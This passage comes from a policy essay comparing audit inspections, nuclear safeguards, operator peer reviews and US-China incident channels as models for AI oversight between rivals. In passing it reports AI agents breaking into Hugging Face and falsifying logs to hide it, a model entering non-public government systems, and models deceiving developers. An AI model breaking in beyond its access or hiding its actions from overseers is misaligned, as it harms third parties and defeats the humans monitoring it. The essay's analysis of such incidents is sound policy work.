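Two weeks before the protocol, five of the most sensitive companies, all state-owned and including the oil groups PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York. In an earlier speech, reposted by NetEase, an American official had suggested this solution for companies that China considered "too sensitive to comply". Inspectors could have complete access partly because Beijing had left them fewer sensitive companies to inspect.

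In May 2023, the PCAOB announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each case, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This rate of seven in eight was higher than the roughly 40 per cent that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, expected for all audits inspected in 2022 (*Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*).

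If the true rate in China had also been 40 per cent, inspectors would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding at least seven bad audits out of eight. But they had not picked the files at random, and audits by the same firm tend to share faults. The PCAOB said that it usually found similar rates when it inspected a country for the first time. The results are better evidence about inspectors' access than about Chinese auditing, because inspectors would probably have found fewer faults if Chinese officials had tidied the papers before handing them over.

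The PCAOB was nevertheless judging its own success, and nobody outside the two governments could check whether anything was missing.

### Access has lasted, but the inspector has changed

The two firms inspected in 2022 audited 40 per cent of the Chinese companies listed in the United States, measured by market share. The PCAOB planned to reach 99 per cent by the end of 2023. In November 2023 it also fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to training tests.

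By September 2025 the inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every Chinese and Hong Kong firm inspected, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech by board member George Botic. He also described a new way around them, which is to use an auditor outside China. Most of the roughly 70 companies based in mainland China that first sold shares in the United States that year did this. The PCAOB can still inspect those auditors, but they may know less about a client whose factories and customers are in another country.

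In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, the first such visit by a PCAOB chairman, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 China had insisted that the inspectors work from Hong Kong, so their presence in Shanghai suggests access has widened. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side had promised not to lower its standards in China. Washington was scrutinising the agreement more closely, but the PCAOB had made no new finding of obstruction.

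The PCAOB has faced more difficulty in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC then replaced the PCAOB's leaders and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (November 2026). He also said inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which might let them cover more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The largest American firms' inspection results improved so sharply in August 2026 that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are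 the Big Four auditors PCAOB inspection results too good to be* (2026) asked whether the audits or the regulator had changed.

Nothing published shows that inspections in China have become less strict. But American inspectors could use their access less even if China kept every promise it made in 2022. An AI inspectorate would face the same danger, since governments that had worked hard to win a right of access might later stop paying for inspectors to use it.

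### Which parts of the deal AI rivals could copy

China wanted access to American capital, and the United States lost nothing by providing it, because American investors wanted Chinese shares and American exchanges earned fees from them. The closest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips, but every chip the United States supplies may help a rival catch up.

The files were also commercial, and knowing how an auditor checked a retailer's sales would not help an inspector build a better weapon. AI companies have some similar records, such as who approved a release and whether promised tests were completed. Foreign inspectors could read these in a third country, much as the PCAOB first read Chinese papers in Hong Kong. Letting inspectors read files but not copy them also protects personal data, because nobody can memorise thousands of names. It would protect a training method much less,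 because an inspector could remember it.

The United States made a threat that China could not match. China described the protocol as reciprocal, but the United States conceded almost nothing, because hardly any American companies were listed in China. A reciprocal AI agreement, by contrast, would open American laboratories to Chinese inspectors. Each government can threaten the other's supplies of chips or minerals, but neither can demand access while conceding as little as the United States did in 2022.

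The PCAOB also had the advantage of starting with a full list of what it was entitled to inspect, because every company listed in New York publishes its accounts and names its auditor. No such list exists for unreleased AI models. A developer can also keep its most sensitive model out of every foreign market, much as PetroChina withdrew its shares from New York.

AI legislators could more easily copy the deadline. A threat of exclusion would be more believable if the law set a date and gave regulators no power to waive it, provided that the country had something to withhold. The EU could write such a law for models sold in Europe.

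If Chinese inspectors had held the same rights as the PCAOB, they could have asked the American laboratory for its record of the model that broke into outside networks, and questioned the people who ran the test. To obtain those rights, China would need to control something that American developers wanted as much as Alibaba wanted its New York listing, and that China could take away without doing itself too much harm.

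## What agencies of rival states have done together

Rival states have sometimes opened sensitive sites to each other, or admitted mistakes, without a threat like the one that opened Chinese audit files. Brazilian and Argentine officials have inspected nuclear plants in each other's countries since the early 1990s. Soviet and Western operators of nuclear reactors joined the same safety association in 1989, before the Cold War ended. Neither arrangement is quite a regulator network or an independent inspectorate.

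### Two neighbours that inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina competed for influence in South America for most of the twentieth century, and by the 1970s each was building a nuclear industry that could have led to a bomb. Neither had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987.

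In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. That December they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which brought in the IAEA's inspectors as well. An inspection works like this:

1. Each national authority sends its plants' accounts of nuclear material to ABACC, which passes them to the IAEA.
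2. ABACC picks inspectors from a pool of specialists nominated by the two governments. Most of them work for nuclear bodies at home and join ABACC only for inspections. Brazilians go to Argentine plants, and Argentines go to Brazilian ones.
3. The inspectors check the accounts against the material itself, usually alongside IAEA inspectors. The two agencies share some equipment but reach their own conclusions.
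4. If the figures don't add up, ABACC's secretariat tells its commission, which has two members from each country, and the commission asks the government concerned to put things right. After a serious breach, the other government may suspend or end the agreement.

The inspector at a Brazilian plant therefore comes from the country with the most reason to inspect it carefully. But two neighbours could also agree to be lenient with each other, and other countries would have no way of knowing. The IAEA's presence addresses that concern. ABACC needs few permanent staff because it borrows officials, much as the Basel Committee does, but ABACC's officials take their own measurements.

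ABACC has also had to deal with industrial secrets. Brazil built an enrichment plant at Resende and put panels around its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, to hide their design. The IAEA wanted to see more, and in late 2004 Brazil agreed to show IAEA inspectors more of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves. The inspectors could then check the uranium that went in and came out without learning how the centrifuges worked.

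The most important fact about ABACC for AI is that it came after Argentina and Brazil had been improving relations for more than a decade. They settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Brazil represented Argentina's diplomatic interests in London during the Falklands War of 1982. Each president privately told the other about his country's enrichment programme before announcing it in public. Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985, and in 1987 Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart round the once-secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In 1990, a year before ABACC began, both governments publicly renounced nuclear explosions.

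Mutual inspection confirmed a choice Brazil and Argentina had already made not to build nuclear weapons, and neither had a bomb to give up. The United States and China have made no such choice about AI. They are closer to where Brazil and Argentina were around 1980, and the first steps worth copying may be the small ones from that decade, such as telling the other country's president about a nuclear advance before announcing it to the press.

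### After Chernobyl

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the world nothing for two days. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Soviet officials had also kept secrets from their own operators. Tests in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with reactors of the same type, had shown that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it, but nobody made sure that the crew at Chernobyl understood the danger.

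Governments agreed on a warning system within five months of the Chernobyl accident. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must tell other countries, directly or through the IAEA, the time, place and nature of any accident that may send dangerous radioactivity across a border. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states also said they would report accidents involving weapons, which the treaty does not require.

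Governments give up little by promising to report a large release of radioactivity, because other countries will detect it anyway, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A government that stays silent gains perhaps two days of secrecy and damages its reputation. AI accidents vary much more in how visible they are abroad. A model that breaks into a foreign network leaves traces there, although the victim may not be able to tell whose model it was. A dangerous test result on an unreleased model leaves no trace abroad.

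The companies that ran reactors went further than their governments. Lord Marshall, who ran England's state electricity generator, brought together utilities from East and West, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. It now covers nearly every commercial reactor in the world. Its main regional centres are in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

WANO's peer reviews involve far more direct observation than the FSB's. About 20 experienced people from other plants, many of them from abroad, spend two or three weeks at the site. They watch the staff run the control room, repair equipment and respond to a simulated emergency. They also review engineering, training, fire protection and radiation protection for workers. They tell the managers where the plant falls short of WANO's standards, and some reviewers come back later to see what has changed.

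WANO keeps the report confidential and has no power to shut a plant. Managers can therefore admit mistakes to people who understand them without the admission reaching a regulator or a newspaper. But confidentiality also means the public cannot tell whether a badly run plant has improved. Reviewers can also miss problems outside the areas they examine. Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, was a WANO member when a tsunami wrecked its reactors in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on daily operations. After the accident, its members added more on plant design and preparations for severe accidents.

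Western operators had good reasons to want Soviet reactors to be safer. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and the accident angered people in other countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and their government closed the country's reactors. Western utilities could help without losing customers to Soviet plants, and training control-room crews gave the Soviet military no help with its missiles.

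The second reason is mostly missing in AI, where American and Chinese developers compete for customers and their governments want the same technology for their armed forces. But some of the practices WANO reviews have close counterparts in AI that developers could compare while revealing little about their models, such as who has authority to stop a training run, how they isolate a dangerous test from the internet and how staff report a mistake. An accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, as Chernobyl did for Italy's reactors, so each has some reason to want its competitors to handle these things well.

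### The institutes that test together, without China

The nearest thing to a regulator network for advanced AI began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The members started with joint tests. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it invented facts when asked about a supplied text. They also tested how much small differences in method changed the results, and the effect was large enough to worry them.

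A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated thousands of prompts that asked for help with crimes or tried to get round the models' safeguards. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, examined fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks.

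This coordination is useful, and it doesn't require anyone to report anything bad about a secret model. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this work better, with Britain as coordinator. They dropped "Safety" from the name, as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs.

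China attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed its declaration, but it is not a member of the network. It had no obvious body to send in 2024, and by the time its AI safety association appeared in February 2025, American aims had changed. CAISI had orders to guard against foreign regulation, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. An American delegation with those instructions is unlikely to propose China as a member. Because the network includes only allies and friendly states, its record gives no evidence about what rivals can do together.

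### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI directly. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, but announced no agreement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of the meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. Both announce a regular dialogue on the risks and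 benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither side said much more in the following weeks. Wallstreetcn reported that when a Bloomberg reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred him to the department responsible.

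Bessent and He ran the September talks, and the two sides prepared the next round within their existing trade talks, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. This arrangement is very different from Slaughter's networks of officials who do the same job. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can make commitments that a testing laboratory cannot, but they would need help to recognise a dangerous test result. They also bargain over tariffs and minerals, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their work on AI safety.

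On 10 November Bessent said the Americans expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on Chinese access to chips.

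### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Xi publicly called on the two countries the same day to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. In July he had called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry had said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that it was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

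After the summit Trump sounded milder. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may see no contradiction, because a bargain with one rival leaves him free to reject rules written by many countries. A warning line can also work without common rules for developers, so the disagreement over global regulation harms it less than it would a licensing scheme.

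Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said American laboratories had to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

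This understanding is less substantial than the headlines suggested. VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. Nor has either explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be very hard because an outsider watching a drone strike cannot tell whether an officer pressed a button first.

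United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for the 27th of the month. It is unclear from public reports whether that meeting took place. A later article in the same newspaper said that on 3 December a minister at China's embassy in Washington still listed AI safety among the subjects on which the two countries should coordinate more closely. The presidents were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

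### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Washington and Moscow solved the same problems for nuclear weapons over about 25 years. They set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled. In 1971 each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres to exchange notices about missile launches and arms treaties. The American centre, in the State Department, is staffed day and night. Its staff handle many routine messages, so they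 would already know the system if an urgent one arrived.

Crisis calls between China and the United States have been less successful. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a "habit of talking" before a crisis. The refused call is an example of what happens without one. A channel that carried a routine message every week, even about testing methods, would be harder to leave unanswered in a crisis than one used only in emergencies.

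Specialists disagree about which incidents should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

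Channels built on these thresholds would cover very different incidents. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. That would count under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's, unless officials judged the economic harm serious. In June, an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. Neither threshold clearly covers that, because the service was in a third country. The American model in the opening example broke into outside networks but caused no known harm, so Triolo's trigger might cover it but Chan's would not.

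A low threshold for using the line would reveal more and help each side learn what normal incidents look like. A high one would spare both governments embarrassment, but the line might go unused for years. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, suggests separating accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could deal with smaller accidents among themselves.

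None of this helps if the government doesn't know about the accident. Triolo says both governments first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. California's law requires companies to report such incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office may pass the reports to Washington but doesn't have to. The law covers loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Federal and Chinese officials might therefore never learn of a break-in that hurt nobody.

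Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. The rule deals with harm to networks and data inside China, so a developer that found an alarming ability while testing a model could probably tell nobody without breaking it.

### Why anyone would believe the call

Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, EconoTimes reports. That risk gives a government a selfish reason to report its own accidents, which it doesn't have for bad test results. If an American model shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, China would already know that something had happened, and the United States would want it to know that the shutdown was an accident.

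But a real attacker would also want to claim that the damage was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the shutdown was an attack, and believe that an innocent American government would always call. If an attacker would always call too, a call should leave their estimate at 30 per cent. If only half of attackers would call, it should lower their estimate to about 18 per cent, which may still be too high to reassure them.

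Suppose the American caller also explains how to stop the model, for example by naming the accounts it has taken over. An attacker would rarely give that away, and if only one in ten did, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The numbers are invented, but on this reasoning officials should probably agree in advance on what a warning must contain. It should include details that the other side can use and check within minutes, because an apology alone would do little.

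Such details could also expose how the model works. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

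### Sorting the work by what it gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), offers a way to choose among joint safety research projects by comparing four risks. A project could help everyone build more dangerous models, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by planting a flaw in shared software. The researchers think research on verification and on shared protocols carries less of this risk than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure.

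For *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read more than 40 government and company documents in English and Chinese. They found that both sides were concerned about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms, and suggested these among the subjects for talks. Shared concern is a good reason to put a subject on the agenda, but a poor guide to what officials can safely exchange, because two governments may both want transparent algorithms and still refuse to show their own.

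Four tasks recur in the proposals, and they differ in what they reveal and in whether the other side can check what it receives.

| Task | What a rival learns | Whether a rival can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | That an accident happened, and something about what the model can do | Partly, if the accident reached its own networks |
| Evaluation methods | How the other side tests for danger | Yes, by running the test on any model it has |
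| Safety techniques | How to make a model safer, and sometimes more useful | Yes, by trying the technique |
| Reports on one's own models | How advanced a developer is | Not without access to the model |

Evaluation methods seem the easiest place to begin, and Bessent put them on the American agenda. Bucknall and colleagues are right to be cautious about some of these methods. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions, and perhaps answers, that an expert had to write. Realistic hacking exercises can train a model to hack as well as test whether it can. The two sides could still share the format, the scoring rules and the harmless questions, and withhold the dangerous ones.

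Rivals have a longer history of sharing safety techniques. In the early 1960s the United States developed electronic locks that prevented anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials talked publicly about the idea, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt it. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares this with later cases in which Washington withheld safety techniques. He argues that states can share a simple device by describing the general idea, but sharing a complex one requires scientists from both sides to work closely together, which reveals far more information.

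AI techniques can fall on either side of that line. The idea of testing a model under conditions that appear unmonitored to it can be stated in one sentence. But training models on people's judgements of their answers, a method some researchers developed partly for safety, also made chatbots good enough to sell. A government that shared such a technique with a rival would have helped it commercially as well.

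Rival states have also tested verification methods together. In 1988, after years of argument about whether the Soviet Union was exceeding a limit on underground nuclear tests, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Both governments could see how well the instruments worked and what information they revealed, and in 1990 they ratified the treaty that set the limit. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test monitors for AI chips together, using old chips running programs that neither side cares about.

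None of these cases shows how a state could check a rival's reports on its own unreleased models without access to them. Brazil and Argentina sent inspectors to each other's nuclear sites. Gilad Abiri, in an opinion piece for Caixin, proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could discuss those duties without disclosing anything about a particular model, and each could then impose them at home.

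Regular exchanges of tests might also make it easier to recommend a test without giving the reason, as Trager and colleagues propose. If the American laboratory had never sent Beijing a test, sending one for break-ins during routine tasks would reveal that something had gone wrong. If it sent several tests every month, the Chinese testers would probably run this one with the rest and find the fault if their own models had it. The laboratory would reveal much less, but the Chinese testers might not get to the important test first.
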